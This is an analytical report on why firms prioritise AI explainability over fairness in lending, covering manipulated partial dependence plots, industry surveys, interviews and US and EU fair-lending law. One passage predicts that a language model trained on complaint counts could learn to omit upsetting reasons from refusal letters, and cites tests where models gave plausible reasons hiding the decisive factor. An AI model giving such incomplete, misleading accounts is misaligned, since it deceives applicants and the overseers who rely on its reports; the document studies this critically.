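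Managers and regulators often rely on summaries of a whole model instead of explanations of single cases. One such summary is the partial dependence plot, a chart meant to show how a model's predictions change with one input, such as a driver's age. Huang and Hooker, writing for the Wharton business school, describe research on insurance pricing that they published with Xin in 2025. They found that they could alter a model so that its plot for age looked neutral while its predictions for real policyholders stayed largely the same.

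To calculate such a plot, a computer gives every customer in the records the same age, leaves their other details unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. It then repeats this for each age. If f is the model, n the number of customers and xᵢ everything except age about customer i, the height of the plot at age a is

(1/n) × Σ f(a, xᵢ).

When the computer sets everyone's age to 20, it creates some customers who could not exist, such as 20-year-olds with 30 years of driving experience. The model's predictions for these customers affect the plot but never a real price.

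In this invented example, an insurer has 100 customers. Half are aged 20 with two years of experience, and half are aged 50 with 30 years. The insurer changes its prices only for combinations of age and experience that no customer has.

| Driver | Real customers | Original price | Altered price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20, 2 years of driving | 50 | 900 | 900 |
| Aged 20, 30 years of driving | 0 | 800 | 400 |
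| Aged 50, 2 years of driving | 0 | 600 | 800 |
| Aged 50, 30 years of driving | 50 | 500 | 500 |

With the original prices, the plot shows an average of 850 at age 20 and 550 at age 50, so age appears to matter a great deal. With the altered prices, the plot is a flat line at 650, even though the younger customers still pay 900 and the older ones still pay 500.

Real insurers use many more inputs, and few combinations of those inputs have no customers at all, so altering the model to make its plots misleading can slightly change predictions for real customers. This manipulation works best when inputs are strongly correlated, as age and driving experience are. Plots can also mislead when nobody has tampered with the model, because its predictions for people unlike any in its data may be almost arbitrary.

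Huang and Hooker recommended that companies check the model's output for groups of real customers, such as people in each age band, and treat plots as a reason to ask further questions. In the example, this check would immediately reveal the gap of 400. They showed that the manipulation is possible but don't report catching an insurer doing it. The more common danger may be that a board accepts a reassuring plot and never asks for the prices. Unlike applicants, boards and regulators can obtain evidence about groups, so a misleading explanation does more damage if it convinces them that they don't need that evidence.

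### Training a language model to avoid complaints

Similar pressure could affect the explanations that language models write. Developers train these models partly by scoring their output and adjusting them to make high-scoring output more common. A lender might use such a model to write its refusal letters and score letters higher when they draw fewer complaints. The model could then learn to leave out whatever upsets applicants most, even if nobody at the lender wanted to hide anything.

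This is only a prediction from John-Mathews's argument. But in the loan tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, language models often gave plausible reasons that omitted the detail that had changed the decision, so an applicant might not notice that anything was missing from her letter. It would be safer to use complaints to find decisions that need review, and not to train the model on those complaints.

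## What companies put first in practice

In two recent surveys, companies were more likely to be working on explainability than on fairness. The gap was seven percentage points in one survey and one point in the other, which is only weak evidence that firms favour explanations. Neither survey reported companies' motives. In interviews, people who build and use AI systems described explanations mainly as something for regulators, colleagues and engineers.

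### How many companies work on each

*The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,993 people at all levels of their organizations, which the consultancy McKinsey ran in June and July 2025. Of the 1,753 whose organizations regularly used AI, 28% said their organizations were "working to mitigate" risks related to explainability, and 21% said the same of equity and fairness. Far more chose inaccuracy (54%) and cybersecurity (51%).

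The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, includes figures from a McKinsey survey of business leaders. The survey distinguished risks that leaders "considered relevant" from those their organizations "actively mitigated".

| Survey and question | Explainability | Equity and fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues, 2025: working to mitigate | 28% | 21% |
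| Stanford HAI, 2024: considered relevant | 40% | 34% |
| Stanford HAI, 2024: actively mitigated | 26% | 29% |
| Stanford HAI, 2025: considered relevant | 36% | 30% |
| Stanford HAI, 2025: actively mitigated | 23% | 22% |

The Stanford figures show no settled preference between fairness and explainability. Fairness was three points ahead in 2024 and one point behind in 2025, and either gap could be due to chance. More leaders considered explainability relevant, but organizations that considered fairness relevant were more likely to act on it. In 2025, 73% of them were doing so, down from 85% in 2024, compared with 64% for explainability in 2025. These percentages assume that every organization that acted on a risk also considered it relevant.

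The drop in fairness work from 29% to 22% is probably not just chance. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* covers more than 750 leaders in the earlier round, and its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers about 500 organizations in the later one. With samples of that size, the drop is about 2.8 standard errors, while the three-point drop for explainability is only 1.2. But the two rounds may have reached different kinds of companies, which these calculations don't account for.

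These figures don't measure how much effort companies make. In the effort model, a firm whose customers rarely see fairness devotes 4% of its effort to it, but could still truthfully say it was working on fairness. Survey percentages can therefore be similar even when spending is very unequal. Among companies with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, but the published figures don't separate spending on explanations, fairness and everything else.

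Singla and colleagues found that respondents were more likely to report work on a risk if it had already hurt their organization. A lender may never be hurt by a gap in approval rates that nobody outside has noticed, so it could give fairness less attention even if its managers never thought about customers' trust. Explainability doesn't fit this pattern well, because it was the second most common source of trouble, after inaccuracy, but not among the risks that companies most often worked on.

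Financial companies worry about both bias and lack of explainability. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a global survey, lists them among the top-ranked risks.

### What finance professionals put first

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2025), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025. Ten worked at commercial banks and five at companies that sell AI systems. The rest came from consultancies, development banks and an electronic money company. The researchers asked the interviewees to rank five considerations in using AI: accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed.

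Participants generally treated accuracy and compliance as requirements for any system. Ease of understanding determined whether colleagues would adopt the system, while cost and speed limited what was feasible. Evite and colleagues used the rankings mainly to get people talking and did not publish counts. Counts could have misled readers, since some participants ranked compliance low only because their companies took it for granted.

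Fairness was not one of the five options. Participants could rank it only as part of legal compliance, which the researchers defined to include fair lending rules. The study therefore doesn't show whether participants would have put explanation ahead of fairness. The researchers took the list from earlier literature, so the omission doesn't mean that participants considered fairness unimportant.

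Participants often had regulators in mind when they talked about explanations. One who certifies AI systems said a financial company would not get approval for a system without explainability. Another, at a company that sells AI, said explanations were mostly for the regulator. A participant who spoke directly about clients' trust connected it with accuracy instead, saying that a client who got a wrong answer would never use the tool again.

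A third participant, who sold AI systems in a market with weaker rules, said he didn't really get questions about how a model worked. If regulators create most of the demand for explanations, demand should be lower in such places. One person's experience can't establish this, particularly as most participants worked at European institutions under strict rules, but researchers could test it by comparing countries.

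Explanations also helped to win over colleagues. A developer at one bank had built a credit model that used unusual data, such as how often people logged in to an app or used cash machines. His business colleagues didn't understand his charts of feature importance because they were used to the coefficients of older statistical models, so he sorted the results into simple patterns. He said that nobody would use work he couldn't communicate. The bank later used such models to expand its credit card base by 40%.

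In this case, explanations brought in money by winning the trust, or at least the acceptance, of managers. This resembles Hatherley and colleagues' argument that interpretability is valuable because clinicians will use a system they understand. The case gives a bank little reason to write better letters to the people it refuses.

### Why fairness work gets dropped

Holstein and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people who built machine learning systems at companies and surveyed another 267. The practitioners' teams often learned about unfair results only from customers' complaints or the news. Relying on these sources can work when a single customer can see the problem, such as a camera failing to recognise her face, but it works badly for a gap in approval rates between groups, which no single applicant can see.

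Some lenders don't check their models for unfairness because they believe the models are already fair. Between August 2023 and February 2024, a researcher interviewed 25 people involved with companies that lend through smartphone apps in low- and middle-income countries, including executives, data scientists and investors. Most either had not considered fairness when designing their models or thought it was enough to leave gender out. Others considered their product fair because it offered loans to people whom banks had ignored. A firm that holds either view has no reason to pay for fairness work, even if its customers want it.

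Only one of the 25 people described a specific fairness measure. Her company tried to equalise the loss ratio, which is loan losses divided by revenue, across customer groups. Suppose a lender earns 100,000 dollars from men and loses 20,000 on their unpaid loans, and earns 50,000 from women and loses 10,000. The loss ratio is 20% for both, however many creditworthy women the lender refused. A company can therefore meet this standard and still have a large gap in approval rates.

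Money was another obstacle. A researcher at an organization that invests in these lenders said the lenders had to meet growth targets for their investors and would need more resources to check for fairness. Many of the lenders were start-ups still losing money, and venture capital for financial technology fell by 42% in 2023. A profitable bank could more easily pay for these checks, so established lenders may skip them less often than these interviews suggest.

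Even firms that can afford fairness work may do less of it because it is hard to choose a measure. A chief technology officer in the same interviews wanted a number that would show his model was fair, but had not found one. The lender in the running example treats creditworthy men and women equally by one measure and unequally by another, so its staff would have to agree on which measure matters before they could fix anything. They could add feature importance to the lender's letters without that agreement.

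Large technology companies have cut teams that worked on fairness. Twitter dismissed most of its team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability in November 2022. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, and Meta split up its Responsible AI team later that year. These teams also did other work, and the layoffs at Twitter and Microsoft were part of much larger ones, so the cuts are poor evidence that companies preferred explanations to fairness.

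Some of the work may have moved to other departments. In Stanford HAI's figures, risk and compliance departments had primary responsibility for AI governance at 19% of organizations in 2025, up from 13% in 2024. The share of organizations with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% over the same period. A compliance department will probably focus on what the law requires, which could favour explanations or fairness depending on the country.

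### Who the explanations are for

A 2020 study by Bhatt and colleagues found that organizations used explanation tools mostly to help engineers debug their models, not to serve the people the models affected. *Making Power Explicable in AI* (Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh, 2025) cites this study and a smaller one by Okolo and Lin (2024) of 12 practitioners working on AI projects for social good in poorer countries. Many of the practitioners who used explanation methods said their main reason was to help get their papers published.

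Companies may also want explanations because they don't fully understand their own systems. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were already using AI. *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, by de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, reports that 46% of those firms only partly understood the technologies they used. Even if its customers never ask for explanations, a bank in that position needs them to find its own mistakes.

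Explanations designed for engineers may do little for other people's trust. Jin and colleagues showed neurosurgeons brain scans with coloured areas marking what had influenced an AI system's output. One surgeon called the maps "totally useless without text".

Surveys about explainability may also count research that has even less to do with customers. Mechanistic interpretability examines a model's internal workings so that specialists can debug, monitor or improve it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this research mainly for safety. It can also help reduce bias, as Karvonen and Marks showed, but applicants don't learn from it why they were refused.

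Safety research can also have commercial value. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions. This is direct evidence that at least one AI company expects explanations to sell. But Amodei was describing a plan rather than actual sales, and his main concern was safety. He also cited mortgage assessments as a case where the law requires explanations, so some of the demand he expected comes from legal duties.

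### Other reasons for a gap

Legal duty is probably the best-supported alternative to user trust as companies' first priority. In Stanford HAI's survey, 60% of organizations said that the European Union's data protection law influenced their decisions about responsible AI, and 43% named its AI Act. Only 12% reported no influence from any of the rules or standards listed. On a separate question, 30% said that responsible AI policies had increased customers' trust. The figures aren't directly comparable, since one question asked about influences and the other about results, but they suggest that regulation matters to more companies than customer trust does.

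McKinsey reads the same survey differently, arguing that companies increasingly see trust in AI as good for business and less as a matter of compliance. It notes that companies reported benefits more often than harm, and that some rules had become less influential. The benefits are evidence that responsible AI can be good for business. But the share of organizations reporting no regulatory influence also fell, from 17% to 12%, which is hard to reconcile with a move away from compliance. Part of that fall may be because the 2025 survey added two technical standards to the list of possible influences. None of these answers separates explanations from fairness.

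The law requires explanations but also prohibits discrimination, so legal duty alone doesn't explain why a firm would put explanations first. A firm would do so if the duty to explain were easier to enforce, which is plausible because an applicant at least knows when she has received no reasons.

Companies could have the same preference if making a model explainable barely reduced its accuracy, which seems to be true of at least one kind of explainability. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso describe an experiment with two versions of a credit model, trained on data from the lending website LendingClub. One version could use any pattern in the data. The researchers required some relationships in the other to make financial sense, so that, for example, a higher income could not raise the predicted risk of default. This requirement made the model easier to explain and reduced its accuracy only in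 the second decimal place.

However, the second model pulled very high and very low risk scores towards the middle. Some young borrowers with high incomes, whom the first model had rated as safe, now received higher risk scores. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso warned that such shifts could affect some demographic groups more than others. A lender that adopted the clearer model would therefore have to check again whether it treated groups fairly.

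Other explanations cost more. One participant in the study by Evite and colleagues said that finding counterfactuals for a large model takes a very expensive search. This could matter to firms already struggling with computing bills. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), one in five respondents said their organizations were limiting AI use because of operating costs. Fairness work has different costs, such as collecting data on applicants' gender and, in some cases, giving up profitable decisions. None of these studies reports both sets of costs for the same company, which a fair comparison would need.

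Politics might explain some of the recent decline in fairness work. The US government revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI in early 2025, and that April President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The share of organizations working on fairness fell by seven percentage points between the 2024 and 2025 rounds of the Stanford survey, as one would expect if companies had responded to these changes.

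But the survey covered several regions, and the published figures don't show whether the decline was larger in the United States. The share of leaders who considered the risk relevant fell by four points for both explainability and fairness. Some companies may also have kept doing fairness work under another name, or become less willing to admit to it in a survey. In any case, politics since 2025 can't have caused the preference for explanations that Deepak P and colleagues predicted in 2021.

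### Whether user trust is the reason

None of these studies isolates the effect of user trust on what companies spend. The interviews suggest that trust matters most when the user is a colleague or a business client who can refuse to use the system. They offer much less evidence that companies explain decisions to win applicants' trust. Chan's experiment varied people's motives directly but tested whether they wanted to see an explanation themselves, not whether they would pay to give one to a customer.

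To test whether firms explain decisions to earn trust, researchers could compare lenders that face the same laws but differ in how easily their customers can leave. If firms do, lenders whose customers can leave easily should spend more on explanations than the law requires, while the others should do little beyond the minimum. A company could also show some product managers, chosen at random, evidence that explanations increase customers' trust, show others equally strong evidence that published fairness figures do, and compare the budgets they request. If the managers who saw the fairness evidence asked for more money for fairness, its low priority would partly reflect what managers believe about customers, and better evidence could change it.

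## How law, audits and labels change the balance

In 2026, the US credit regulator weakened the rules against unequal results but left intact lenders' duty to explain refusals. Lenders therefore face less legal risk if they neglect fairness, but as much as before if they neglect explanations. EU law requires explanations and prohibits unjustified gaps between groups, but lawmakers have postponed the AI Act duties that would make companies look for such gaps. Audits and certification labels could make fairness easier to see, but few employers have published the audits that a New York City law requires, and labels don't always raise trust.

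### The duty to give reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited credit discrimination by sex and marital status, and Congress added race, age and other traits in 1976. A lender must usually tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. According to the CFPB's examiner manual, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), a lender that rejects an applicant must either give the specific principal reason or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for it.

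The law is better at making lenders explain their decisions than at making the explanations accurate, because applicants can tell when a lender gives no reasons but can rarely tell when the reasons are false.

### The April 2026 rule on unequal effects

For almost 50 years, federal credit regulations included an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Algorithmic UDAP* that these cases follow the same steps as employment discrimination cases: first a gap in outcomes between groups, then the lender's business justification, then a less discriminatory alternative.

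The woman who was refused a loan in the running example could have started by citing the approval rates of 60% and 45% and showing that counting time in the job contributed to the gap. If the lender replied that time in the job predicts repayment, she could have argued that rent records predict it just as well and produce a smaller gap.

The CFPB's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July 2026, removed this test. The agency now holds that the Act prohibits a neutral criterion only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people with a protected trait. The woman would have to show that the lender counted time in the job to disadvantage women. With an automated model, there may be no such intention, because the model can pick up a proxy that nobody chose.

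The CFPB's main argument is about the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. When the Supreme Court has allowed claims based on effects under other discrimination laws, it has looked for words that refer to consequences, such as "otherwise adversely affect". The Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" sex, race and other traits, and the CFPB does not read that phrase as referring to effects. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) argued that the phrase does refer to effects. Opponents also cited a 1976 Senate report that left courts and agencies free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB replied that a committee report can't override the text.

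The hardest precedent for the CFPB to distinguish is a 2015 Supreme Court decision on the Fair Housing Act. The Court allowed claims based on discriminatory effects under two sections of that law, one of which resembles the credit law and doesn't mention consequences. The CFPB distinguished the two laws by pointing to the housing law's exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless if that law covered only intentional discrimination. But it acknowledged in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after passing the original section, so the exemption is weaker evidence of what the original words meant.

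Lower courts had mostly accepted the older reading, though without much analysis. Two federal appeals courts found that the credit law covers effects, although the Supreme Court later vacated one of the decisions on other grounds. Two other appeals courts assumed the law covers effects but didn't decide the question.

The CFPB also argued that fear of liability could push lenders to take race or sex into account, or to avoid new policies that would expand credit. Opponents objected that it gave no examples of lenders using protected traits in this way, and that the effects test was especially important for AI credit models, where intent is hard to prove. The CFPB answered that liability could burden AI developers and users, and that Congress had in any case chosen the limit. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

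Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's Regulation B rule. In the first, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the National Fair Housing Alliance argues that the rule conflicts with the Act, that the CFPB's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, and that the 32-day comment period was too short. It did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). NCLC represents the plaintiffs in the second suit, so it is not a neutral critic of the rule.

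According to *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law, so a borrower can still bring a disparate impact claim and ask the court to reject the new interpretation.

### What still penalises a gap

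The remaining protections depend on the type of loan and where the applicant lives.

| Protection | Personal loan | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a refusal, or notice of the right to ask for them | Yes | Yes |
| Federal ban on intentional discrimination, including deliberate use of proxies | Yes | Yes |
| Federal liability for unjustified effects | No, according to the CFPB; the Supreme Court has not decided | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act |
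| State liability for unjustified effects | In some states | In some states |

The federal housing department proposed repealing its regulation on disparate impact in January 2026, but a repeal can't undo the Supreme Court's decision on the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB's examiners no longer follow procedures for looking for disparate impact under the credit law. If they find a possible violation of the housing law, they must ask headquarters whether to refer it to another agency.

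Several states have strengthened or reaffirmed their own laws. Maryland wrote protections against discriminatory effects into its fair housing law in 2026, and New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that unequal effects may be unlawful there. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing civil rights protections, including those in lending. Lenders are challenging the rules in at least one state. In *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, Romero (2026) reports that the association argues the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices. The CFPB made a similar argument about the federal test.

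State consumer protection laws may offer another route. Many resemble the federal standard, under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. Applicants can hardly avoid unfair treatment they can't see, so it may fit this definition well. But Gillis and colleagues found that regulators have given little guidance on applying the definition to algorithms, and that seven states exempt most lenders from their laws. A federal court also rejected the CFPB's attempt to treat discrimination as an unfair practice in its examinations.

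One commenter on the April rule predicted that banks would barely change their compliance programmes, because states and private claimants could still sue them over effects. The prediction is more plausible for a national bank with a mortgage business than for an online lender that offers only personal loans in states without such laws. The rule reduces both the online lender's chance of exposure (d in the effort model) and the loss that exposure would cause (L).

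### Explanation and bias in EU law

The EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018, gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

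The Court added that it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, the type that drew the fewest complaints about a sexist refusal in John-Mathews's experiment. A lender could therefore meet the standard with an explanation that helps an applicant try again but reveals nothing about how the lender treats women. The ruling does offer a way to check explanations, because a company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see.

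The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most uses that the Act classes as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and reduce them. It lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose under strict conditions. But it doesn't require lenders to approve different groups at equal rates or to publish each group's rate, so an applicant would still not see the gap between groups.

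These duties on data were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay also covers the provisions that define which systems are high-risk. The Act's right to an explanation depends on that definition, so it may have little practical force until those provisions apply. The older right under data protection law still applies.

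The EU, unlike the CFPB, recognizes liability for discriminatory effects. Its equality law prohibits a neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage in access to services, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. This gives European applicants a legal argument that American applicants may lack, but using it requires evidence about other applicants.

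### Testing results by group

Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, recommends in its standard for AI financial products that companies test results by group whether or not the law requires it. It recommends testing with invented customers who have the same finances but different protected traits, and testing for proxies.

Tests on matched customers would catch a model that marks women down directly, but they would miss the gap in the running example, which comes from differences between the men and women who apply. The lender therefore also has to compare its actual approval rates for men and women.

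Many US lenders can't do this directly, because they generally may not ask about an applicant's sex or race. The exceptions include monitoring of home loans and self-tests that meet certain conditions. Lenders without an exception have to estimate these traits from other information. Some commenters on the April rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could continue making these estimates, but the agency replied that the guidance needed would be too detailed for a regulation.

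When a lender tests privately for a gap, only the lender sees the results, but they could later come out in a lawsuit, and that risk can discourage testing. Consumer Reports points out that a lender that finds a proxy and does nothing about it has created evidence for a claim of intentional discrimination. A cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to test, much as some of Chan's participants avoided explanations when a bonus was at stake.

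Consumer Reports counters that a company that doesn't test can't deny that it discriminates intentionally. This argument is more convincing ethically than legally. When the CFPB discussed damages, it described reckless disregard for the law as intentional behaviour, so a court might not excuse deliberate ignorance. But a claimant would first have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate. Congress gave lenders incentives to test themselves and correct problems in 1996, and making the tests compulsory would remove the choice.

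### Independent audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary that compares selection rates or scores across sexes and racial groups. The comparison is a ratio like the lender's 0.75, so the law makes public almost exactly the information that applicants usually lack.

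Few employers have complied with the law in a way that outsiders can see. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The missing documents don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, and an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

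Enforcement has not resolved this uncertainty. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The law is designed to raise the chance that people see unfairness (v), but it does little to raise the cost of being caught. Fines start at no more than $500 and reach $1,500 for later violations. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so fines can add up, but only if the city acts. The law also sets no ratio that a tool must achieve. An employer can legally publish a bad result and keep using the tool, but it may prefer not to publish because the figure could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The published audits could then make hiring software look fairer than it is.

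A published audit can still be misleading. A ratio for all applicants may hide a gap in one job or location, and an auditor that the employer chooses and pays has some reason to please the employer. A city agency that assigned auditors and collected results from every employer would reduce both non-disclosure and the conflict of interest, though employers would still have to tell the agency which tools they use.

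### Certification labels

Most applicants will never read an audit, but they might notice a label from an organisation that has. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people about such labels and surveyed another 302. In the survey, a label raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. By contrast, in the experiment by Esch and colleagues, a lecturer's assurance that a process was fair had no detectable effect. People may trust a third party more than the person or firm making the decision.

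A later study, *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski et al., 2024), was less encouraging. It found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, and that trust was higher only among participants who trusted the organisation that issued the seal. A lender may therefore gain little from an unfamiliar label, and a new certifier would have to build a reputation before its label could make fairness profitable.

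Neither study shows what a label for group fairness alone would do. Scharowski and colleagues used a Swiss label that also covered security, data protection and reliability. Their interviewees thought labels could ease worries about data, but were less sure that labels could settle doubts about how well a system performs. A lender could earn a broad label mainly through good data protection and benefit from customers who assume the lender also treats women fairly.

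A label raises v only if the certifier has measured results for each group and withholds the label from lenders that fail. If certifiers compete for paying clients, they may lower their standards, and customers can't check a certifier's work any better than they can check the lender's. Regular inspections and a public list of withdrawn labels would help. They would also mean that a lender had more to lose if caught, because it would lose the trust that came with the label.

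### Better tests for explanations

John-Mathews proposed two ways to keep companies from choosing explanations simply because they reduce complaints. In the first, experts would set standards for explanations in advance. A standard could require a lender to state whether gender affected the decision, even though an applicant can't change that factor. This would make direct discrimination easier to see, and a lender that left gender out of its explanation would be breaking a clear rule.

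The standard would not expose the gap in the running example, because the lender's model doesn't use gender. Experts could fix this by requiring each letter to include approval rates for men and women. Fairness would then be as visible to applicants as the explanation, though some would misread the figures, as many of Utz's participants did. Lenders would also lobby over the standard's wording, and they have more to gain from a weak standard than any one applicant has from a strong one.

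The second proposal, testing explanations for denunciatory power on a planted bias, raises the chance that someone notices unfairness if the planted bias resembles the real one. A company could easily pass by planting direct use of gender, which people recognise, and never testing a proxy such as time in the job. It could also design its explanations around the bias it expects. A regulator could prevent this by planting several biases without telling the company which ones, and fining companies whose explanations hide them. Even then, the test would show only that people can spot the planted biases, so the regulator would still need the company's actual approval rates.
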